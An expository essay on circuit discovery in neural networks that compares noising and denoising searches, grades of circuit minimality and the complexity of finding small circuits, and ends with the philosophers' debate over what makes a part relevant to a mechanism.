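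All of these sets have three members, but none passes both tests. Keeping only {A1, A3, A4} gives an output of 1, and so does removing {A1, A2, A3}, which leaves A4. Only the set of all four inputs passes both tests, and it is not minimal for either. The result also depends on requiring removal to abolish the output. If removal only has to weaken the output, removing {A1}, {A2} or {A3, A4} is enough. A theorem about hitting sets, discussed below, relates the two kinds of set in general.

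Chen and colleagues generalize from this example to a two-part rule. The smallest faithful circuit has every AND and ADDER connection and one connection from each OR gate. The smallest circuit that passes the removal test has every OR and ADDER connection and one connection from each AND gate. But the second part fails when one gate feeds another. In the toy example, cutting just the two connections from B1 and B2 to the output is enough to bring the output to 0. An earlier version of *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* states the assumption that every receiver feeds the output directly, which would exclude such cases.

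### What search algorithms do with an OR gate

Testing every combination of components would reveal all the gates but is impractical, so search algorithms take shortcuts, and most of them use noising.

ACDC, the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, is greedy. It starts at the output and works backward, noising one connection at a time. If the output changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC drops the connection for good and leaves it noised while testing the rest. Suppose it tests the toy inputs in the order A1, A2, A3, A4. It keeps A1 and A2 because noising either one lowers the output. It drops A3 because A4 alone still satisfies the OR. With A3 noised, noising A4 lowers the output, so ACDC keeps A4 and returns {A1, A2, A4}. If A4 had come before A3, it would have returned {A1, A2, A3}, so which OR input survives depends only on the order of testing.

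Greedy denoising starts from the altered prompt and restores connections instead. Restoring A1 changes nothing, so the algorithm drops A1 from the set but leaves it restored. Restoring A2 then switches B1 on, so the algorithm keeps A2. It also keeps A3 and A4, returning {A2, A3, A4}. On this example, greedy noising finds one of the smallest sets that preserve the output, and greedy denoising finds one of the smallest sets whose removal eliminates the output.

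Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates every connection's effect from gradients. It multiplies the change that noising would make to a connection's activation by the slope of the metric at the original activations. Chen and colleagues built small transformers whose gates are functions of the sum s of two inputs, each normally 1. Their OR gate computes 1 − max(0, 1 − s), which is flat at s = 2, so EAP gives both inputs a score of 0. Their AND gate computes max(0, s − 1), which has a slope of 1 at s = 2, so EAP finds both inputs. For denoising, EAP takes the slope at s = 0, where the OR gate has a slope of 1 and the AND gate is flat.

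Unlike ACDC, EAP removes nothing while scoring, so it never tests A4 without A3. It can therefore miss every input of an OR gate. In the toy example, it would return {A1, A2}, which alone gives an output of only 1.

Edge Pruning, a third method, learns a number for each connection that controls how much of the original activation gets through. It adjusts all the numbers together to preserve the output with as few connections as possible. Removing both inputs of an OR gate would change the output, and keeping both would use more connections than necessary, so the method tends to keep one, and the starting values of the numbers determine which.

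### The experiments on GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tried all three methods on GPT-2 small with three tasks: the Mary-and-John task, the "1517 to 15" task, and a pronoun task in which "Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves". They measured changes in the output mainly with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

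They first checked the labels on the Mary-and-John task by removing one or two connections into the same receiver. The table shows how much the receiver still affected the output, measured as a KL divergence.

| Label | Both connections intact | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

The pattern almost exactly matches that of ideal gates. Part of this follows from the labeling rule, since a connection is labeled OR only if the noising search left it out. The more informative result is that removing two OR connections together eliminates the receiver's effect, which would not happen if they were irrelevant.

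Next they combined noising and denoising in a single search. In ACDC, they added the two changes in the output before deciding whether to drop a connection. In EAP, they added the two estimates. In Edge Pruning, they learned one set of numbers by noising and another by denoising, then averaged the two sets. Combining them at most doubles the computation a search needs. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) later used the same combination.

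If noising searches keep an arbitrary OR input, repeated runs should return different circuits, and combined searches should vary less. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair of circuits differed. With Edge Pruning, 1,000-connection noising circuits for the Mary-and-John task differed from one another by about 90 more connections than the combined circuits did. The gap was 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. If EAP keeps no OR inputs at all, its noising circuits have little randomness for the combined search to remove. The ordering fits the account, but the large gap for Edge Pruning could also arise because averaging two separately learned sets of numbers tends to even out random variation, whether or not the network contains any OR gates.

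They then tested completeness in the later sense. These are the accuracies on the Mary-and-John task after removal of a 500-connection circuit, where lower means a more complete circuit:

| Search method | Noising | Denoising | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| EAP | 61% | 41% | 38% |
| Edge Pruning | 55% | 43% | 43% |

The combined circuits did better than the noising circuits, especially with EAP, but denoising alone achieved nearly all of the improvement. The account predicts this for ACDC and Edge Pruning, because one input from each AND gate is enough for the removal test. It fits the EAP result less well, because denoising with EAP should miss both inputs of an AND gate and so leave the gate working after removal.

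The combined circuits also did better on completeness in the original sense. When Chen and colleagues knocked out 30 random sets of two to five components, the average gap between circuit and network was 0.3 for the combined circuits and 1.2 to 1.6 for the three standard methods. This is a more direct test for missing backups, although the scores varied a lot from run to run.

Combining the searches gave a clear advantage in faithfulness only with EAP. With ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and the denoising circuits were clearly worse. The earlier version of *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* concedes that, without a significant gain in faithfulness, it is hard to show that its circuits are better than existing ones. The paper's own account gives no reason to expect a gain with ACDC or Edge Pruning, because one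 input per OR gate is enough for faithfulness and only EAP misses both. The case for the combined circuits therefore rests on completeness, and someone who wants only a small sufficient circuit has little reason to prefer them.

Circuits that tie on faithfulness may also differ in ways the score doesn't show. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size found by four search methods, including ACDC and EAP. They scored each circuit by KL divergence and counted how often it gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL score agreed with the model less often.

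### Do the labels describe the network?

The labels depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. Suppose a network contains only ADDER gates. If the noising search keeps 150 connections and the denoising search keeps 100, at least 50 connections appear only in the noising circuit, and the rule wrongly labels them AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give the two circuits roughly equal sizes. They justify this with a misalignment score, which for AND labels is low when removing two connections has about the same effect as removing one. The one-or-two-connections experiment checks the same property, so it is not a fully independent test of the labels. Making the sizes exactly equal would create another problem, because the number of connections found only by noising would then have to equal the number found only by denoising, whatever the network was like.

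The mix of connections found also depends on the search method. ACDC finds similar numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections in GPT-2 small, while Edge Pruning finds far more ADDER connections than AND or OR connections. Chen and colleagues explain that Edge Pruning evaluates connections individually, and each input of an AND or OR gate gets only part of the credit for the gate. Since both methods search the same network, these proportions can't be treated as facts about GPT-2 small.

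The labels agree with some independent evidence. Wang and colleagues had already worked out what many heads do in the Mary-and-John task. Chen and colleagues compared their gates with those findings and found that OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, such as detecting the repeated name, while AND gates typically joined heads with different roles. The labeling rule doesn't use the heads' roles, yet this is the pattern we should see if OR gates join interchangeable parts and AND gates join cooperating ones.

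Unlike all-or-nothing gates, real components also have effects that vary by degree. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads as lossy OR gates and cite a finding that backups compensate for about 70% of an ablated component's contribution. Noising such a component would still show about 30% of its effect. A search with a low threshold would keep the component, and the rule could label it ADDER, while a search with a high threshold would miss it, and the rule could label it OR.

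In larger models, the two tests can also give their highest scores at different depths. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) scored components with both tests and found the highest denoising scores in layers 17 to 22 and the strongest noising effects in layers 26 to 35. The paper suggests that the model builds up the information in the middle layers and is most vulnerable to disruption in the late ones. In the Nobel example, by contrast, denoising picks out the last component in the chain.

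Some combinations fit none of the three labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can't identify an XOR gate, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Changing one input always flips an XOR gate's output, so noising and denoising would both detect it, and the rule would mislabel it as an ADDER.

The AND and OR labels depend on which prompt counts as the original. Suppose a component signals "plural" only if both of its inputs do. With "girls" as the original prompt and "girl" as the altered one, this is an AND gate. If we exchange the prompts, it becomes an OR gate, because a single "singular" input is now enough to produce the original signal. The denoising search of Chen and colleagues is their noising search with the prompts exchanged. If a dataset contained every pair in both orders, the two searches would have the same objective, and the rule could not distinguish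 AND gates from OR gates.

Much of the conflict between the tests comes from changing one component at a time. In the toy example, noising A3 and A4 together lowers the output from 2 to 1, which reveals the OR gate without any denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply this idea in their search by noising large sets of heads first and gradually moving to smaller ones. In GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they compared scoring the sets by noising alone with scoring them by two combinations of noising and denoising. Noising alone did at least as well as either combination on both faithfulness and removal, although the estimated differences were all smaller than one standard deviation. Starting with large sets improved the removal scores and slightly lowered faithfulness, because it favors heads that matter in combination.

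## How small can a circuit be, and how does that bear on necessity?

In the four-input example of the previous section, greedy deletion ended with one of the smallest sufficient sets. But in some networks it stops at a circuit several times larger than the smallest sufficient one, even though removing any single component would break the circuit it found.

### Four grades of minimality

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan distinguish four grades of minimality. All four presuppose a pass-or-fail test of sufficiency, for example that the circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the network's. A circuit that passes the test is

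- quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal makes it fail;
- locally minimal if removing any single component makes it fail;
- subset-minimal if there is no non-empty set of components that one can remove without making it fail;
- cardinally minimal if no circuit anywhere in the network passes with fewer components.

Each grade implies the ones listed before it. Subset-minimality is the definition given in set notation at the start, under which no proper subset of the circuit is sufficient. The 2022 minimality score doesn't fit on this scale. In the OR network, {A, B} passes it but isn't even quasi-minimal.

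Hadad and colleagues illustrate the grades with a network of six components. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. Its output is the XOR (written ⊕) of all six components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The components are

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

Two equal values cancel in an XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network returns x₂. Removing a component means setting it to 0, and a circuit passes only if it returns x₂ for all four combinations of inputs.

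| Circuit | What one can still remove | Strictest grade it meets |
|---|---|---|
| {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆} | v₆ alone, or a canceling pair | Quasi-minimal |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃} | v₂ and v₃ together | Locally minimal |
| {v₂, v₄} | nothing | Subset-minimal |
| {v₁} | nothing | Cardinally minimal |

The circuit {v₂, v₄} works because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Hadad and colleagues give {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but removing any one of its five members breaks it, so it is also locally minimal. Of the 64 possible subsets, 16 pass the test. All 16 are quasi-minimal, 8 are locally minimal, 5 are subset-minimal and one is cardinally minimal.

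The example also shows that we may learn little about necessity from a small sufficient circuit. Removing any one of v₁ to v₅ from the full network breaks it, so by the usual ablation test all five are necessary. Yet the smallest sufficient circuit, {v₁}, omits four of them, and {v₂, v₄} omits v₁.

### When deleting one part at a time works

Greedy deletion goes through the components one at a time and drops each one if the rest still pass the test. In the XOR network, it removes only v₆, whatever the order. Removing v₁ loses x₂, and the other four cancel in pairs, so removing any one of them leaves its partner uncanceled. The procedure therefore stops at five components, although one would be enough.

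A component that greedy deletion keeps early on may become removable after later deletions, so Hadad and colleagues also describe a version that repeats the pass until nothing changes. This version always ends at a locally minimal circuit, though with n components it may need on the order of n² tests instead of n. Repetition doesn't help in the XOR network, because the first pass already ends at a locally minimal circuit.

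Greedy deletion returns a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. Suppose greedy deletion returns a circuit C, and let C′ be any smaller circuit inside C. Pick a component c that is in C but not in C′. Greedy deletion kept c because the other components remaining at that point failed the test on their own. Those components include all of C′, so if C′ passed, they would have passed too. Since they failed, C′ must also fail.

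The XOR network violates monotonicity because {v₁} passes but {v₁, v₂} fails. Any component that works against the behavior can cause the same problem. In another example from Hadad and colleagues, the input x lies between 0 and 1, and three components each pass on x. The output adds the first, subtracts the second and adds the third, giving x − x + x = x. The third component is sufficient alone. But removing the first or the third gives 0, and removing the second gives 2x, so greedy deletion keeps all three.

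Trained networks contain components of this kind, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that make the right name less likely. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a circuit of 189 attention heads that scores higher than the intact model when the researchers replace the output of every other head at the position where the model answers. The other heads must therefore lower the score on balance, and adding a few of them to the circuit could bring it below a required minimum score.

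Hadad and colleagues restore monotonicity by making the test stricter. They require the circuit to match the network for every value the outside components could take over a range of inputs, rather than for one fixed value. The range must include every test input. A component added to the circuit takes its true value, which is one of the values the test already covered.

Their proof assumes that values the components take on different inputs can also occur together on a single input. In the XOR network they can't, because v₂ and v₃ are always equal. The components of a trained network also depend on shared inputs, so they will rarely satisfy the assumption exactly.

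To see how the stricter test would affect the XOR network, we can let each component outside the circuit freely take either of its possible values. Any of v₁ to v₅ could then flip the output if it were outside the circuit, so a circuit passes only if it contains all five. The set at which greedy deletion got stuck is now the smallest sufficient circuit. Greedy deletion is therefore reliable on this network under the stricter test, but the smallest circuit is five times as large as before.

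### Blocking sets

Monotonicity also gives an exact relation between sufficiency and necessity. Hadad and colleagues call a set of components a blocking set if every circuit that passes the test includes at least one of them. When the test is monotonic, the blocking sets are the sets whose removal makes the full network fail the test.

Say that one set hits another if they have at least one member in common. The theorem then has two halves, which both assume monotonicity:

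- The smallest sufficient circuits are the smallest sets that hit every blocking set.
- The smallest blocking sets are the smallest sets that hit every sufficient circuit.

The sufficient circuits are exactly the sets that hit every blocking set, so the smallest sufficient circuits are the smallest of those sets. To prove this, first suppose a sufficient circuit C missed some blocking set B. Removing B would leave C intact, so by monotonicity the network would still pass, and B would not be blocking. Conversely, suppose C hits every blocking set but is not sufficient. Removing everything outside C leaves only C, which fails, so the set of everything outside C is blocking. C doesn't hit that set, which contradicts the assumption.

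The OR and AND networks from the first section both satisfy monotonicity for the output 1:

| | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuits | {A}, {B}, {A, B} | {A, B} |
| Blocking sets | {A, B} | {A}, {B}, {A, B} |
| Smallest sets that hit every blocking set | {A} or {B} | {A, B} |
| Smallest sets that hit every sufficient circuit | {A, B} | {A} or {B} |

Swapping "sufficient" and "blocking" in the description of one network gives the description of the other. Redundancy makes the smallest sufficient circuit smaller and the smallest blocking set larger, so finding a very small sufficient circuit in a redundant network is weak evidence that the network needs that circuit.

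A single component is necessary when it is a blocking set by itself. Under monotonicity, this happens exactly when the component belongs to every sufficient circuit. A researcher would therefore have to know all the sufficient circuits to infer from them that a component is necessary. Knowing one sufficient circuit shows only that every blocking set shares at least one component with it.

Removing a blocking set makes the network fail the sufficiency test, but this can require much less than abolishing the behavior. The four-input network of the previous section outputs (A1 AND A2) + (A3 OR A4), which is normally 2. If a circuit must keep the output at 2, then {A1}, {A2} and {A3, A4} are blocking sets, although removing any one of these sets lowers the output only to 1. The smallest sets that contain at least one input from each blocking set are {A1, A2, A3} and {A1, A2, A4}, the same sufficient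 sets as before.

If a circuit only has to keep the output above 0, a blocking set must eliminate the behavior entirely. The smallest blocking sets are then {A1, A3, A4} and {A2, A3, A4}, and the smallest sufficient circuits shrink to {A3} and {A4}.

The theorem therefore connects sufficiency and necessity only when both use the same threshold. Suppose a circuit passes if its faithfulness is at least 90%. Then a set is blocking if removing it lowers the network's score by more than 10%. This corresponds to a kill score above 0.1 on Vaidyanathan and colleagues' scale, where 1 means the behavior is abolished.

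### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues tried these ideas on four small image networks. The components were single neurons in the network for handwritten digits and convolutional filters, which each respond to a small visual pattern, in the other three. For each small batch of images, usually three of the same class, they ran greedy deletion twice. One run tested sufficiency only on the images themselves, requiring the circuit's score for the correct class to stay close to the network's. (The runway network outputs a number for steering an aircraft, so there they compared that number.)

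The other run required a proof that the circuit's output would stay close to the network's for every image that differs only slightly from an original at each pixel. To prove this, they combined the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then used a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output, to bound the difference between the two outputs.

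They also used the verifier to check how many circuits from the first run would hold up over the whole region. The table gives averages, and "robust" means the circuit stayed within the tolerance throughout:

| Network | Components | Size, tested on images | Robust | Time | Size, with proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
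| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

The circuits with proofs are all robust by construction, but they have one to three more components on average and require thousands of times more computation. Most of the ordinary circuits failed on some image almost indistinguishable from one on which they had passed, so their small size was partly a result of the weak test.

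A second experiment varied the replacement values instead of the images. Circuits that greedy deletion had found with zeros or averages often failed when the outside components took values from slightly altered images. Depending on the network and the replacement, only 33% to 63% stayed within the tolerance. Proofs again took far longer, up to about 90 minutes per circuit for the photo network, but the resulting circuits weren't always larger. In the digit network, they averaged 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zeros and 19.2 for averages.

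The size of a circuit also depends heavily on the chosen tolerance. In the digit network, raising the permitted difference in score from 0.5 to 3 shrank the proved circuits from an average of 22.0 neurons to 12.3. Allowing pixels to change five times as much raised the average from 15.8 neurons to 28.8, nearly the whole network.

Hadad and colleagues applied the hitting-set theorem to 50 images of digits. For each image, they looked for blocking sets of up to three neurons, then computed the smallest set containing at least one neuron from every blocking set they found. Any sufficient circuit must also contain a neuron from each of these blocking sets, so it can't be smaller than this hitting set. If the hitting set also passes the sufficiency test, it is a smallest possible circuit.

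In some cases it did pass. In others, greedy deletion had already reached the lower bound, so its circuit was as small as possible. For one image, which was excluded, the procedure returned an empty circuit because the test passed even with every neuron replaced. Each image took thousands of calls to the verifier. The guarantee relies on monotonicity.

### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

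These experiments involved networks with a few dozen components. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that a better algorithm would make the same guarantees available for large networks. It studies MLPs whose components are single neurons, where ablation means setting a neuron to zero.

Their basic problem is to decide whether a given network has, for a single input, a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons. They prove that this is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, since one only has to run it. But an algorithm that always found such circuits quickly (in time polynomial in the network's size) would also quickly solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly now. Most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists, an assumption known as P ≠ NP.

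The proof turns a known hard problem into one of finding a small circuit. The hard problem is to decide whether some k people in a group all know one another. The proof builds a network with one neuron for each person and one for each pair who know each other. A pair neuron fires only if both of its people's neurons fire, and the output fires if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons do. With only k person neurons, that many pair neurons can fire only if all k people know one another. So anyone who could quickly find a small enough sufficient circuit could quickly find k such people.

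Adding neurons to a circuit in this network never stops the output from firing, so the test is monotonic and greedy deletion quickly finds a subset-minimal circuit. But for k = 3, greedy deletion might keep three separate pairs, which use six person neurons, when three mutual acquaintances would need only three person neurons. Finding the smallest circuit is therefore hard even when no neuron suppresses the output.

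Adolfi and colleagues obtain similar results for several related problems:

| Problem | One input | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that together hit every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Check that removing up to k neurons from a given set never changes the output | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
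| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Fast | Open |

"NP-hard" means at least as hard as an NP-complete problem, and the coNP classes contain the corresponding problems in which a "no" is easy to check. Σ₂ᵖ is thought to be harder still. If a circuit must match the network on all inputs, even checking a proposed circuit is difficult, because one has to show that no input makes it fail.

Adolfi and colleagues call a set that hits every sufficient circuit a necessary circuit. Under monotonicity, this is the same as a blocking set. They also describe it as the neurons that are part of all circuits for a behavior, which is a stronger condition. In the OR network, {A, B} hits every sufficient circuit, although neither A nor B belongs to all of them.

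Assuming P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can find the smallest sufficient circuit in every network. Under a further standard assumption, the problem stays hard even if the network is shallow and the circuit is small. No fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or get arbitrarily close to the smallest size in proportion.

But these hardness results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out exhaustive search in a tiny network, or a method that works well on the networks people actually train. For a single input, researchers can also translate the problem into logical satisfiability, for which good general-purpose solvers exist. Checking for redundancy is manageable if one only considers removals from a small set of components suspected of being redundant. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether a fast method exists for finding some subset-minimal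 circuit, whatever its size, when monotonicity fails.

A binary search can easily find a quasi-minimal circuit for a given input. It starts by listing the components in any order and removing the first half. If the circuit still works, the search removes more components, and otherwise it removes fewer, halving the uncertain range each time. For the roughly 32,000 connections of GPT-2 small, this would take about 15 tests. The search ends with a sufficient circuit that is known to fail without one particular component, but possibly thousands of its other components are superfluous.

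Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would also explain why its circuits can contain superfluous parts. This is plausible, but the proofs don't establish it. Greedy deletion returns an oversized circuit even in the six-component XOR network, where the smallest one can be found by trying all 64 subsets.

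### A certified circuit for walking

If a circuit has very few removable parts, researchers can test every subset of them instead of assuming monotonicity. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) did this for a circuit in a simulation of 4,604 neurons. The simulated neurons are connected according to a map of a fly's nerve cord, and the network produces the rhythm of walking.

Earlier researchers had reduced the network to a circuit of 148 neurons: one that receives the stimulus, 144 motor neurons, and three interneurons that link them. The stimulus neuron and the motor neurons have to stay, because without them there would be no input or no output to measure. The substantive claim is therefore that three of the other 4,459 neurons are enough.

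Mahdavi and colleagues scored how rhythmically the motor neurons fire, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 32 runs with random parameters that they had not used in any search. For each reduced network, they report how much of the score is lost and in how many runs the score stays above the original researchers' threshold of 0.5.

| Neurons kept | Average loss | Runs above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All 148 | 0.017 | 32 of 32 |
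| 148 minus one, two or all three interneurons | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| 148 with interneuron 1167 replaced by neuron 86 | 0.078 | 31 of 32 |
| 148 plus neuron 86 | 0.0004 | 32 of 32 |

The circuit is sufficient with a permitted average loss of 0.05. It fails in all seven cases where one or more of its three interneurons are removed, so it is subset-minimal with the other 145 neurons fixed. Mahdavi and colleagues don't claim that it is cardinally minimal. To show that, they would have had to rule out about 9.9 million other sets of one or two interneurons.

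The paper describes the three interneurons as individually necessary within the deletions tested. These deletions started from the 148-neuron circuit, not the full simulation, so they show local minimality but not whether the full network needs each neuron. The full network may well not need interneuron 1167. One search ended with a 319-neuron circuit that lacked it and lost only 0.03, although that figure comes from the less precise simulation used for searching.

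The result also depends on the tolerance. If the permitted loss is 0.10 instead of 0.05, the circuit with neuron 86 in place of 1167 is also sufficient, so neuron 1167 no longer belongs to every sufficient circuit.

Mahdavi and colleagues call their results certified, but their guarantee is weaker than the proofs for the image networks, which cover every input in a region. It statistically bounds the average loss and how often the circuit fails. With no failures in 32 runs, the failure rate is below 9.1% at 95% confidence. In the worst of those runs, the 148-neuron circuit had a loss of 0.332, far above the permitted average. Adding neuron 86 reduced the worst loss to 0.004, but any of the three stricter grades of minimality would exclude this neuron because the circuit passes without it.

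## What makes something part of a mechanism, according to philosophers of science?

Neuron 86 in the simulated nerve cord makes the walking circuit more reliable and can almost replace one of the circuit's interneurons, but the circuit works without neuron 86. Whether it is part of the mechanism for walking depends on what being part of a mechanism means. Philosophers of science have debated this since the 2000s, mostly with examples from biology.

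Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), define a mechanism as a collection of entities whose activities and interactions are organized so that they are responsible for some phenomenon. Their main example is a roundworm that backs away when something taps its head. Biologists explain this mechanistically by describing how touch-sensitive neurons turn the tap into an electrical signal, other neurons pass the signal on, and muscles then contract. Each mechanism is for a particular thing the worm does, just as each circuit in a neural network is for a particular behavior.

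In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Carl Craver required a good explanation to describe "all and only" the relevant components and features, a standard that Baumgartner and Casini (2025) also defend in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. "All" resembles completeness in the original sense. "Only" differs from minimality because it rules out irrelevant parts, such as the many parts of the worm that have nothing to do with backing away, but not redundant ones. If A and B are both relevant in the OR network, then {A, B} is the right answer, although either could be removed.

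So the standard depends on what makes a part relevant to what the system does. Philosophers call this relation constitutive relevance. Being inside the system isn't enough, because, as Couch points out in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* (2011), waste products float through the eye without contributing to color vision. Correlation with the system's behavior isn't enough either. Blood flow in the brain increases when people perform mental tasks, but Craver argued that it isn't part of the mechanism, because preventing the increase doesn't stop people from performing the task.

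### Changing the part and changing the whole

Craver's proposal is called mutual manipulability. A component is relevant to what a system does if

- the component is part of the system;
- some change to the component's activity changes what the system does;
- some change to what the system does changes the component's activity.

If neither change is possible, the component is irrelevant. Craver and colleagues connect these conditions with three kinds of experiment, each with a counterpart in neural networks.

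| Experiment | In the worm | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up, inhibitory | Remove a touch neuron, tap the head and see whether the worm still backs away | Ablate or noise a component and see whether the behavior breaks |
| Bottom-up, excitatory | Stimulate the neuron with a current and see whether the worm backs away | Denoise the component and see whether the behavior returns |
| Top-down | Tap the head and record from the neuron | Switch from the altered prompt to the original one and record the component's activation |

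The usual tests of necessity and sufficiency are all bottom-up. The top-down experiment also requires the component to respond when the behavior is switched on. Craver used this requirement to separate components from background conditions. A person needs a beating heart to complete a half-written word, but doing the task doesn't change the heartbeat, so the heart is not part of the mechanism for completing words.

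Craver excluded both the heart, which fails only the top-down condition, and blood flow, which fails only the bottom-up one, as if a component had to meet both conditions. Craver and colleagues maintain that mutual manipulability was meant only as sufficient evidence of relevance, and that a part that meets only one condition is an undecided case. Baumgartner and Casini reply that this conflicts with the 2007 book, because failing a merely sufficient condition could not have excluded blood flow.

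### Can anyone change a whole without changing its parts?

The notion of "changing" in mutual manipulability comes from the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation. To show that X affects Y, an experimenter has to intervene on X in a way that could affect Y only through X. Otherwise, the intervention might have changed Y in some other way.

Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), argue that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way with respect to its parts. One of their examples is the mimosa, a plant that moves when touched, as certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. The movement can't differ unless something in the cells differs, so anything that changes the movement also changes the cells.

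If a hand touches the plant and both its movement and its cells change, the movement may have changed the cells, the cells may have changed the movement, or the touch may have changed both. The first two interpretations treat a whole and its parts as cause and effect, which most philosophers of mechanism reject because a cause must be distinct from its effect. The third violates Woodward's rule. Under that rule, no part ever satisfies mutual manipulability, but relaxing it to allow interventions that change a whole and its parts together means that parts and wholes count as causing each other.

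Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* (2018), avoids the problem by dividing the whole's behavior into stages. Suppose a mouse swims around a pool searching for a hidden platform. Where the experimenter places the mouse affects the later activity of its hippocampus, a brain region that maps space, and this activity affects when the mouse finds the platform. Entering the pool and reaching the platform are both stages of the search, but neither overlaps with the hippocampal activity in between, so ordinary causation can connect each stage to that activity. On Krickel's account, a part is relevant if an earlier stage of the whole's behavior causes the part's activity and this activity causes a later stage.

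The account applies first to single occasions. A normal mouse's stomach plays no part in the search. But Krickel imagines a mouse with a weak stomach that growls whenever the mouse moves quickly, and the growling affects its movements. The stomach is part of the mechanism of movement for this mouse, though not for mice in general. Similarly, circuits for single prompts can differ from a circuit for a whole task.

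Craver and colleagues now treat the phenomenon as a process that leads from an input to an output, here from the tap to the worm's retreat. A component is relevant if it lies causally between the input and the output, and a top-down experiment is just an intervention on the input. Experiments on neural networks already work this way. Researchers change the prompt, which changes the activations and the answer, rather than directly changing the model's answer of "Mary". The objection about wholes and parts therefore has little force against these experiments.

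### Matching the experiments

Craver and colleagues require all three experiments to succeed before concluding that a component lies between input and output. The activity that experimenters produce or suppress must also be the same kind as the activity they record when the phenomenon occurs naturally, and overlap with it in range. For example, brushing a worm's head with a hair makes a touch neuron fire faster, and stimulating the neuron extremely strongly can kill it. But this doesn't mean the neuron lies between the brushing and its own death, because no hair could make it fire that fast.

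Multiplying a component's activation by ten may change the network's output without showing anything about what the component does at its usual values. The matching condition gives a philosophical reason for replacing activations with ones from real inputs rather than with zeros, as Conmy and colleagues do for practical reasons.

Baumgartner and Casini object that three matched successes can still mislead if each occurs under different conditions. Their example is abstract, but we can restate it with an attention head and three types of Mary-and-John prompt:

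- On type 1, the head is always on, whatever the names are, and the answer depends on its being on.
- On type 2, the head is always off, but switching it on artificially produces the answer.
- On type 3, the head turns on in response to the names, but the answer depends only on another head.

Ablation succeeds on type 1 prompts, stimulation on type 2 and recording on type 3, and the values match because the head is only ever on or off. But information about the names does not travel through this head to the answer on any prompt. To detect this, Baumgartner and Casini recommend blocking the other routes and checking, under fixed conditions, whether changing the input still changes the output.

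Noising with a well-chosen prompt does much the same thing. Suppose researchers copy the head's activation between two prompts of the same type that differ only in the names. On types 1 and 2, the head has the same activation in both prompts, so copying changes nothing. On type 3, copying changes the head's activation but not the answer. Copying correctly shows no effect on any type, whereas setting the head to zero on type 1 would break the behavior and make the head look like part of the route.

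Philosophers also disagree about whether parts that never change count as components of a mechanism. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the axle on which the pedals turn. Pedaling doesn't alter it, but the bicycle won't move without it. Craver and colleagues count it as a component, though their test can't detect it. Baumgartner and Casini respond that something unaffected by the input can't be causally between input and output. They add that if stable conditions count anyway, gravity and road friction count as parts of cycling too.

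The connection that carries only positional information in Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer is a standing condition of this kind. It looks essential when researchers replace its activations with zeros, so those who use this method are in effect counting standing conditions as components. Researchers who replace activations with ones copied from other inputs are leaving standing conditions out.

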